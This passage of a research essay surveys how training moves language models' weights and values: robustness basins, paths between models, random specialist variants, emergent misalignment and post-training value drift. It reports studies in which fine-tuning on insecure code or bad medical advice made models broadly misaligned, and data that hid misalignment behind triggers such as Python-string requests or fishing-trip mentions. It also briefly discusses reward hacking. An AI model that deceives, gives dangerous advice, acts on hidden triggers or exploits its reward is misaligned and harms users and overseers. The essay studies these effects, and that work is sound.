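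Larger models have wider basins. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the one with half a billion weights hardly had a basin, and the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. This fits the biological models in which larger systems tolerate more random changes. Basins also tended to be wider for easier tasks. A model's behaviour can still change inside a basin. The models often phrased their answers differently there while still getting them right, and a value that no test measures could change too.

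Each capability has its own basin. According to Chen and colleagues, pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) creates a broad basin for basic language skills, and later stages add basins for safety, mathematics and programming. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basic one, and the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the basic one. The researchers compared only finished chat models, so they inferred the order in which the basins formed. Still, the different widths show that one random change can destroy some capabilities and spare others. A learner can therefore stay viable by one test after it has left the safety basin.

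The researchers also searched for the most damaging direction of the same length. They found no basin along it, and even the smallest step they tried destroyed every capability. Fine-tuning fell between random directions and this worst case. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official further-trained version looked much like a random one, while the direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, had a narrower basin.

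They put the edge of the basin at an *α* of 0.003, which for 7 billion weights is a distance of about 251:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
| --- | --- |
| Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, with smaller or larger steps | 0.25 or 3.1 |
| Return to the version before chat training | 26 |
| Official further-trained version | 152 |
| Random change at the edge of the basin | 251 |
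| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related mathematics model | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, although one fine-tuned model on their list lies 359 from its starting point. A random change of 1,821 would wreck Qwen2.5-7B, but the last row lists a working model at that distance. The viable region is therefore far larger than the basin around any one model, and a learner can leave the basin and stay viable if it moves in the right direction.

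### What basin size guarantees

A mathematical bound links the size of a basin to how much performance fine-tuning can destroy. Suppose we add independent random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every weight. Let *S* be the model's average score with this noise, between 0 and 1, and *S*′ the same average after fine-tuning has moved the weights by a distance *D*. Then

*S*′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*S*) − *D*/*σ*)

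where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The noisy copies of the old model form a cloud, and those of the new model form the same cloud shifted by *D*. If *D* is small compared with *σ*, the clouds overlap so much that their average scores cannot differ greatly, whatever the test.

For example, if *S* is 0.9 and *σ* is 0.003, a move of 0.003 leaves an average score of at least 0.61, and a move of 0.006 leaves at least 0.24. If the basin were twice as wide, with the same *S*, a move of 0.006 would leave an average score of at least 0.61.

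These distances are tiny compared with 251, the distance between a typical noisy copy and the original. That distance is large because the noise adds up over 7 billion weights, but along any single direction the copies spread only about 0.003. The bound has to hold even when fine-tuning moves the weights in the worst direction. Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed radius of 0.01, and even the short run on harmful examples went seven times further. The bound also applies to the average of the noisy copies rather than to the model itself, so the theorem is valid but guarantees nothing about the fine-tuning people do in practice.

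There is better evidence that wide basins help in practice. Chen and colleagues pretrained two small language models and widened the basin of one by adding noise to its weights at every step. When they fine-tuned both on Alpaca, error on the original kind of text rose by 0.40 in the model trained with noise and by 0.55 in the other. Both learned the new material at nearly the same rate, so the wider basin helped preserve old abilities without blocking new ones.

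Developers might be able to make learners more robust in this way, but they could not count on ordinary training to do it. Basins widened during pretraining in this experiment, but Chen and colleagues mention concurrent work suggesting that very long pretraining leaves models less robust to noise.

### Paths between separately trained networks

A basin describes the weights near one model. To find out whether viable states form one region, we also need to know whether separately trained models are connected. Two networks are mode-connected if a continuous path of low error joins them in weight space, and linearly mode-connected if the straight line between them is such a path.

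Straight lines between two viable settings of the weights often fail because reordering a network's units changes its weights but not what it computes. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two units. Each unit multiplies the input *x* by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights 1 and −1, the network computes |*x*|. If we swap the units, the weights become −1 and 1, and the network still computes |*x*|. But halfway along the straight line between these settings, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. Curved paths fail too, because each weight has to pass through zero, and when one does, the network outputs zero for all positive or all negative inputs.

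A spare third unit removes the obstacle, as the tolerance setting did for the three-setting learner. The spare can gradually take over the first unit's job, so the first unit can change sign and take over the second unit's job. The second unit can then change sign and take over from the spare. The network's output stays the same throughout.

In a real network, a layer of *n* interchangeable units has *n*! equivalent orderings, and two training runs rarely end up with the same one. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, explain that straight paths between two models usually appear when the models share the early part of their training or when someone reorders the units of one to match the other.

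Fine-tuned versions of one model meet the first condition. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of the language model T5 on the same task with the examples in different orders, then tested 24 mixtures along the straight line between two copies. Performance held up throughout, and also did so when the two copies learned from separate halves of the data. When the researchers instead trained small added modules from different random starting points, performance dropped sharply along the straight line, but they found a curved path without a significant drop.

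Separately pretrained models can be connected too. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found curved paths of low error between separate pretraining runs of GPT-2, an older language model, although straight lines between the runs hit a barrier of higher error. This was true even when the runs used different optimizers, the rules that turn error into changes in the weights. They also prove that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the perfect solutions that respect a given optimizer's limits form one connected set. But in a narrow network they construct, two optimizers reach perfect solutions with an unavoidable barrier between them.

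The effect of extra width strongly resembles percolation, in which extra dimensions connect viable states. But "sufficiently wide" can mean about 10²² units, which is the width the proof requires for one of the optimizers on 1,000 examples with ten generic features each. The theorem shows how extra width can remove barriers, and the evidence for real networks comes from experiments.

Those experiments search for a path between two known models. Yao and colleagues connected pairs of image generators, and pairs of models that match images with captions. They repeatedly moved a few layers towards the target, rescaled the weights and retrained the model until its error was low again. With a simpler optimizer, the retraining failed when the models were far apart. A path between two models shows that the second is reachable from the first, or nearly so. It doesn't show that drift is likely to lead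 there, because a drifting learner has no target to guide it along such a route.

None of these studies measures values along a path. Yao and colleagues track error and test performance, and Qin and colleagues track what a model knows about its tasks. In Qin and colleagues' study, moving from a copy fine-tuned on one dataset to a copy fine-tuned on another for the same kind of task lowered performance on the first dataset and raised it on the second almost steadily. No mixture did much worse than both copies. If values behave like this, a learner could move gradually from one set of values to another without failing its tests. We could check by mixing the weights of two equally capable versions of one model that have different values, and recording each mixture's preferences.

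Experiments on trained behaviours, including personas, come closer to testing changes in values. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, kept a model's weights fixed and trained a shift that adds the same numbers to each layer's internal activity whatever the input. They trained shifts for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, persona or format, and repeated the training for each behaviour from different random starts. The worst point on the straight line between two shifts for the same behaviour kept a median of 99% of the gain. But both ends of the line had the same behaviour, so the experiment does not show how one persona would turn into another.

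### Specialists near pretrained weights

Large models are robust to random changes in their weights, but the resulting models differ in how well they perform. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights, and measured the share of changes that improved performance on a task by at least a given margin. This share rose with model size, from small models that were already close to the best version in their neighbourhood to large ones that had many better versions nearby.

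The improved versions were specialists, since a change that helped with one task often hurt another. Gan and Isola scored 500 random variants of each model on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The larger the model, the less a variant's rank on one task predicted its rank on the others.

This need not conflict with the flat basins, even though Gan and Isola used changes of a size at which Chen and colleagues report constant mathematics scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Those scores come from one random direction, while Gan and Isola sampled hundreds. They also point out that pretraining combines many tasks, so its overall error can be flat where performance on individual tasks is not. This resembles the biological finding that robust systems can have many new traits nearby. Gan and Isola compare it to the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution favours genomes from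 which an individual can quickly learn what it needs.

They turned the finding into a training method that makes up to 5,000 random variants of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers by vote. It mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of computation, though some of the gains were superficial. On a school mathematics test, a 3-billion-weight model reached 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had worked out correctly but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from newly solved problems.

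In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They added a random number to the score a language model gives each possible next word or word fragment, kept the same numbers for every question, and then selected and voted as before. On a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of random weight changes. With 5,000 variants each, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did significantly better on three.

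Ordinary random sampling followed by a vote also explained much of the gain in strong models, though weak ones needed the selection step. The training method's good results are therefore poor evidence for a dense population of experts in the weights. Dufour and colleagues say that their findings don't rule out useful structure there. Gan and Isola's counts of improved variants did not involve voting, so the voting result doesn't affect them. But those counts may have a modest explanation, because most of the immediate changes in word choice caused by the weight changes matched a simple linear shift in the scores.

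In experiments published in November 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that a fixed shift worked as well as a standard fine-tuning method that can treat every input differently, with an average accuracy of 0.746 against 0.745 across 17 tasks and 18 models. They conclude that the original model already has most of the ability and only needs to be shifted in the right direction. The results suggest that random search succeeds if the region of suitable shifts is wide enough to hit by chance, which would explain why random changes find some specialists and miss others.

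To test this, they measured each region by lengthening, shortening and rotating the trained shift, then looked for experts among random changes to the weights. The search never found an expert in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, but found one 17% of the time in the widest quarter. It found none in any model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, so adding randomness is not enough for every behaviour. But the link between a region's width and the search's success is moderate (a rank correlation of 0.43, in the models where the search found anything), and the researchers measured the regions in internal activity, whereas the search changed weights.

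Gan and Isola suggest that there may also be "thickets of personalities" around pretrained models, but they did not measure any. If these thickets exist, choosing among random variants by their test scores could change a model's personality by accident. Region width would then help predict which personalities arise this way, much as a trait's frequency does in biology. It would be less useful for predicting the results of deliberate training, which can aim at a narrow region.

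### How few directions training uses

Even if a network could survive changes in billions of directions, training might use only a few of them, which would make its course easier to predict. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) found an example in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained image classifiers in 2,296 different ways and saved about 150,000 snapshots. They represented each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to every possible label for 50,000 training images, which made it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. A map with three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure of the distances between snapshots, and one with 50 preserved 98%.

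Networks of different designs followed distinguishable routes, but the starting weights and the details of training made little difference to the route. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common route.

These routes track the networks' predictions, so the networks' weights could still be far apart. All the networks were also learning the same correct answers. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions to the task rather than to any lack of flexibility in the networks. If this is right, training is predictable in the respects that the task determines, and the shared route gives us no reason to expect that values the task leaves open will also change predictably.

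Results for the weights themselves are mixed. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) finds that the weights of certain small networks move mostly along a few fixed directions throughout training. For language models, *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning uses few directions and stays close to its starting point, but notes that pretraining does neither. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), the useful directions are few but change during training. The first several steps still indicate most of the eventual movement, so an observer might be able to forecast a short run from its early steps, but not a long series of updates from a fixed set of directions.

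Weight changes may be harder to forecast, even over short periods, when a model learns unwanted behaviour. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary training with training in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. The main directions of weight change shifted more between an early and a late checkpoint in the model that exploited the flaws. Such a shift could serve as a warning sign, but a developer couldn't tell from it what the model was coming to prefer.

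How much a model's answers change may matter more than how much its weights change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less of their earlier abilities.

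The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of a model's answers have changed, here on the new task:

KL = Σ *p*₀(*y*) log [*p*₀(*y*)/*p*(*y*)]

where *p*₀(*y*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training. In a small image network, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in language models 71%. The size of the weight changes, the share of weights that changed and the number of directions involved did not predict it consistently. This counts against using distance in the weights as a general measure of drift.

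The image network had to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture, so a picture could have several correct labels. Supervised training pushed the network towards whichever correct labels were in its examples, while reinforcement learning tended to keep the correct labels it was already likely to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so which correct labels the network learned mattered more than the training method.

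The experiments measured skills, not values. If values follow the same pattern when the task doesn't determine them, a learner's current values are a good first guess at what its values will be after reinforcement learning on its own answers. Predicting its values after supervised training would have to start from the training examples, which developers could also use to steer those values directly.

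## Which value changes fine-tuning finds first

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples sometimes changes its values on subjects the examples don't cover. In the best-studied case, emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Many different datasets produce this wider change even though nobody requests it, so we can ask whether the need to stay viable has anything to do with it.

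### The original finding

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Experts surveyed about the result failed to predict it.

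Later work reproduced the effect but found that it varied between models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments with insecure code, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. Both findings could be right, because the two models consistently affected in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments have more than 200 billion weights, while the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion.

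A model can give misaligned answers without having acquired new values. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) distinguishes a model that brings risky financial advice into every conversation from one that has taken on a generally hostile persona. Harmless data can also produce some misaligned answers. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), models fine-tuned on aesthetic and scatological preferences had misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5%, similar to some published rates for insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Rates of a few percent are therefore weak evidence of a change in values.

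### A narrow solution and a general one

A model trained on bad medical answers could fit them with a narrow solution, in which it gives bad medical advice and otherwise behaves as before, or a general solution, in which it becomes broadly misaligned. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why training favours the general solution.

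They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice in about 60% of its medical answers and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To confine the misalignment to medicine, they first tried adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When they reduced it to a twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

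What worked was a direct penalty on change elsewhere. They trained the model to minimise

loss on bad medical advice + *λ* × KL divergence on other subjects

where the KL divergence compares the model's answers with the original chat model's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough *λ*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty could be deceptive. Some models trained with one also gave no misaligned general answers, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general solution in a form too weak to show.

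The researchers obtained narrow and general solutions in three forms. One was a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at a middle layer. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, and its rank limits how many independent directions it can use.

### Efficiency and stability

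In this study, a solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure this, Soligo and colleagues scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change than the general solutions to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

To measure stability, they replaced part of each learned change *x* with noise *y* at right angles to it:

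*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *ε* *y*

A larger *ε* means more noise. In all three forms and at every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

They then took models that had learned the narrow solution and kept training them on the medical examples without the penalty. The models reverted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. The narrow solution was therefore at most a very shallow minimum of the medical loss, and the penalty had kept the models there. Further training with the penalty also eventually moved a model from the general solution to the narrow one, which the researchers don't find surprising because the penalty is so strong.

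The general solution is a smaller change to the model than the narrow one, but it alters behaviour more. Its answers diverged from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, even on medical questions. Anyone who expected supervised fine-tuning to preserve as much of the model's behaviour as possible would have wrongly predicted the narrow solution.

The order may depend on the data. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found that affected models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before any misalignment was detectable. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of training progress. They suggest that medical advice is closer in meaning to their test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. Models trained on code can thus learn the narrow skill first and undergo the broad value change later, much as Soligo and colleagues'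 models left the narrow solution when training continued without the penalty.

### What a condition costs

One explanation for the general solution's lower loss is that the narrow solution depends on a condition, roughly "if the question is medical, give bad advice", and has a high loss whenever the model applies that condition wrongly. Training usually measures loss as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the answer in the example. The loss is small when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0.

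Suppose a generally misaligned model gives every bad medical answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. A narrowly misaligned model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognises the question as medical, but only 0.01 when it doesn't. If it fails to recognise one question in 20, its average probability is about 0.86, which is better than 0.8. But its average loss is

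0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 4.605 ≈ 0.33

which is worse. The narrow model has the lower loss only if it misses fewer than about 2.6% of the questions.

The arithmetic is correct, but it's unclear whether real models misfire this often. Language models recognise medical questions very reliably, and a model in doubt could treat a question as medical without becoming hostile on every other subject. Another explanation is that a change of personality is simpler to learn, because it shifts all answers in the same way, whereas a conditional policy must link particular inputs to particular outputs. Early in training, a crude personality change may already work well while a crude conditional policy still makes many mistakes.

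Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposes that an adapter with little capacity can't build a new skill, so it has to amplify a persona the model already has. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, since the lowest ranks learn too little and the highest can learn the task itself. Cundy tried 18 ranks from 2 to 512 and found a peak around 50. But misalignment was only about 2%, most of it came from two questions, and some remained at high ranks.

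Models learn conditional behavior when the training data favor it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. With 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was still 22%.

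They got a similar result with recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 9% of its answers were misaligned. In both experiments, the misconduct within the triggering context was broader and more extreme than anything in the training data, which misfires alone don't explain. The condition limited when the misaligned persona appeared but didn't make the persona narrower.

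### A search for other outcomes

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better aligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it again, which might move a model from one minimum of the loss to another.

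They then compared runs in pairs. If one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another, the difference in scores might point to a different minimum. The largest such difference was almost 19 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but only about 4 with 200 general questions and about 2 with 320 questions on harmful subjects, so the large differences had come mostly from the small number of questions. Training loss predicted alignment well, with a correlation of up to 0.84, and runs that fitted the bad advice better were generally more misaligned.

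This fits the findings of Soligo and colleagues. Their narrow solution has a higher loss than the general one, so a search for better alignment at a similar or lower loss would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues also varied only the schedule, using one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that their runs may have reached different minima that all produce misalignment. Their result is evidence that ordinary changes to training don't lead to a better-aligned solution, but we can't infer from it how many solutions exist.

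### Predicting misalignment from the earlier model

Fine-tuned models give misaligned answers to some questions far more often than to others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions those would be. They recorded the activity as the model read each test question, measured its strength along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to the scores for harmlessness after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the linear model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. For a model trained on financial advice and tested on 1,414 general questions, the typical error was about 20 points out of 100, against 26.5 for guessing the average every time.

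The pretrained model's activity, before any assistant training, predicted the scores about as well, so some of the unevenness in misalignment comes from pretraining. But the linear model had to be trained on the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the method can't forecast misalignment before fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the more the model's activity on a test question overlapped with its activity on the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed both. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

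In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given type of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, as measured by multiple-choice questions. A forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast.

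A forecaster scored 0.80 on models and datasets it hadn't seen by combining four measurements: how often the misbehaviour had increased in earlier experiments, how often the target model already chose the bad answer, how strongly the data pushed towards that misbehaviour, and how strongly the data pushed towards any misbehaviour. It relied mainly on the last measurement when judging a dataset, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or misbehaviour. Value changes of this kind are therefore fairly predictable for someone who has seen many earlier cases, although the original result surprised experts, who had no earlier cases to go on.

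### How far training channels value change

By channelling I mean that different training data lead to the same change. 

Soligo and colleagues report that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets produces a similar internal direction for general misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words, by their contribution to misalignment. The same heads held three of the top five positions in every fine-tuned model.

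*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes that individual examples would cause. In a misaligned Mistral model, when an insecure-code example was randomly paired with a secure-code one, the insecure example pushed the weights more in the direction of the model's harmful answers 87% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Both models were already misaligned, so the comparison doesn't establish that insecure code and harmful answers were linked before fine-tuning.

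The resulting behaviour varies more. Domingues and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions. A typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviours, four times what measurement noise would produce. Someone who knew that a dataset would cause misalignment could still be wrong about whether the model would become deceptive, prejudiced or servile.

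The concept of misalignment that fine-tuning picks up presumably comes from pretraining, but removing that concept isn't easy. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the material about AI behaviour in the pretraining data of four models. All four, including those that were better aligned before fine-tuning, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

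### Ease of learning and viability

None of this requires a viability limit. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, nobody tested intermediate versions and discarded the ones that failed. The models moved to the general solution because it reduced the loss, but the narrow solution also worked and gave bad medical advice at least as often. Training could reach either solution from the other. In the terms used for the three-setting learner, both solutions are viable and reachable, but they differ in probability under a given kind of training.

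The general solution is also preventable, since the penalty removed it. A penalty need not reduce task accuracy much. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares penalties for models that learn from another model's answers. A strong KL penalty cut misaligned answers from 30% to 4% but reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%. A penalty on drift in one internal direction cut misaligned answers to 6% with no loss of accuracy.

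The resemblance to phenotype bias, in which common traits appear first, is also limited, because training could find a value first even if random changes to the weights would very rarely produce it.

Ease of learning can become a viability limit if the viability test is strict enough. In the example with the misfiring condition, the general model had a loss of 0.22 and the narrow one 0.33. A developer who kept only versions with a loss below 0.30 would reject the narrow model, although it gave the bad answers a higher probability on average. A developer who only checked how often the model gave the required answers would keep both. A self-modifying learner that has to beat its predecessor's loss at every step might reject narrow solutions that a more lenient test would allow.

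### An experiment to separate the causes

The general solution is simpler, more stable and lower in loss, so we can't tell from the existing experiments how much each property matters. To find out, researchers could extend Soligo and colleagues' return experiment by starting many copies of a model at the narrow solution, removing the penalty, and varying one thing at a time while training continues.

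To test whether stability matters, researchers would vary the noise in training, which pushes models out of solutions that tolerate little disturbance. Some copies of the model would train with little noise, using all the examples at every step instead of a small random sample, and taking very small steps. If these copies kept the narrow solution while the others became broadly misaligned, stability would be an important cause. If they became broadly misaligned just as readily, the lower loss would be enough to explain the change.

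To test the role of simplicity, researchers could make the condition easier to represent. Before any harmful training, they could teach the model to switch from one harmless style to another whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, then put the marker in every medical question. The narrow solution could then use a reliable switch the model had already learned. If more copies stayed narrow, the difficulty of learning a condition would be part of the cause. The loss on individual answers would help explain why, since misfires would concentrate the narrow solution's extra loss in a few answers, while a generally clumsy solution would spread it more evenly.

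To test viability, researchers would check each copy every few steps and restore the previous version if it failed. One group of copies would have no test, another would have to give bad medical advice often enough, and a third would have to stay below a strict limit on the loss. The groups would otherwise train identically. We already know that models can become broadly misaligned without a test, so if the tested groups did so at the same rate as the untested one, the need to stay viable would not help explain the change. If only the strict limit made the change faster or more certain, the cause would be the choice of test, which a developer could change without changing the training data.

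## How far later training can redirect a model's values

To reverse an accidental change in a model's values, a developer has to train the model towards particular values on purpose. How well this works depends on how steerable the model is.

Companies usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in two stages, together called post-training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, and the second is preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

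### What each stage changes

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured models' values at intervals during both stages, using 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The averages of these three probabilities were the model's value on the topic.

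Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between two points in training. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the average comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest level. If support for a topic rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.45 and comes within that peak's interval after 100 of 1,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.1.

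The researchers trained Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' values quickly, even though developers use both of the datasets involved to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smallest Llama model's neutrality on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive.

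Preference optimisation on two popular datasets generally changed values less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, but this understates some of their results. One method raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than training on Alpaca raised support on immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the better and worse answers usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style.

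To test this explanation, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. The outcome on immigration depended on the method:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rewards preferred answers but penalises departures from the starting model. It changed support by 0.02 at most, whichever side the researchers rewarded. Weakening the penalty allowed more drift.
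- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support by 0.53 when they rewarded supporting answers. When they rewarded opposing answers, which the model had rarely given before, it moved only part of the way.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. It raised support by 0.15.

The loss that DPO minimises helps to explain why the starting point matters. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, it is

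−log σ(*β* log [*p*(*w*)/*p*₀(*w*)] − *β* log [*p*(*l*)/*p*₀(*l*)])

where *p*₀ and *p* are an answer's probabilities before and after training, *β* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how much the odds of *w* against *l* have changed. Suppose training multiplies those odds by 20, and *w* and *l* are the only possible answers. If *w* started at 40%, it ends at 93%, but if it started at 2%, it ends at only 29%. The loss is the same in both cases.

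### Whether the order of training matters

Post-training methods can have different effects when applied in a different order. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared five sequences of post-training. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. A model's agreement score is the share of its answers that match the first group's majority, excluding answers that match neither majority.

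All five training sequences begin with supervised fine-tuning. One stops there, and the others add DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers the model gives to the same question.

Models usually became more one-sided than their data. When 70% of the examples favour one group and the model sides with that group 85% of the time, the excess is 15 points. The average excess over three models and three pairs of groups, calculated from the paper's results, depended heavily on the sequence:

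| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

In eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair, the excess on covered questions was larger when DPO came last. When Liu and colleagues repeated all five sequences with two more random seeds, models still exaggerated the imbalance in their data. On other questions, the order made little difference on average, and the models were less one-sided than their data. The excess on covered questions largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

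Part of this order effect comes from the experiment's design. Every stage except the last used balanced data, so changing the order also changed which method received the unbalanced data. Comparing GRPO alone with GRPO after DPO avoids this problem, because GRPO received the unbalanced data in both cases. In that comparison, a first round of DPO on balanced data halved the excess. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from.

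The researchers also tried to remove existing preferences. They gave 11 copies of a Llama model political leanings that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on data that were between 40% and 60% Democratic, could bring every copy back to an even split. With DPO, balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples. When GRPO was part of the sequence, some copies did not return to an even split with any mixture. The copies that went through both DPO and GRPO kept the most of their original leaning, but they had also received two rounds of slanted training, rather than one, before the attempt to correct them.

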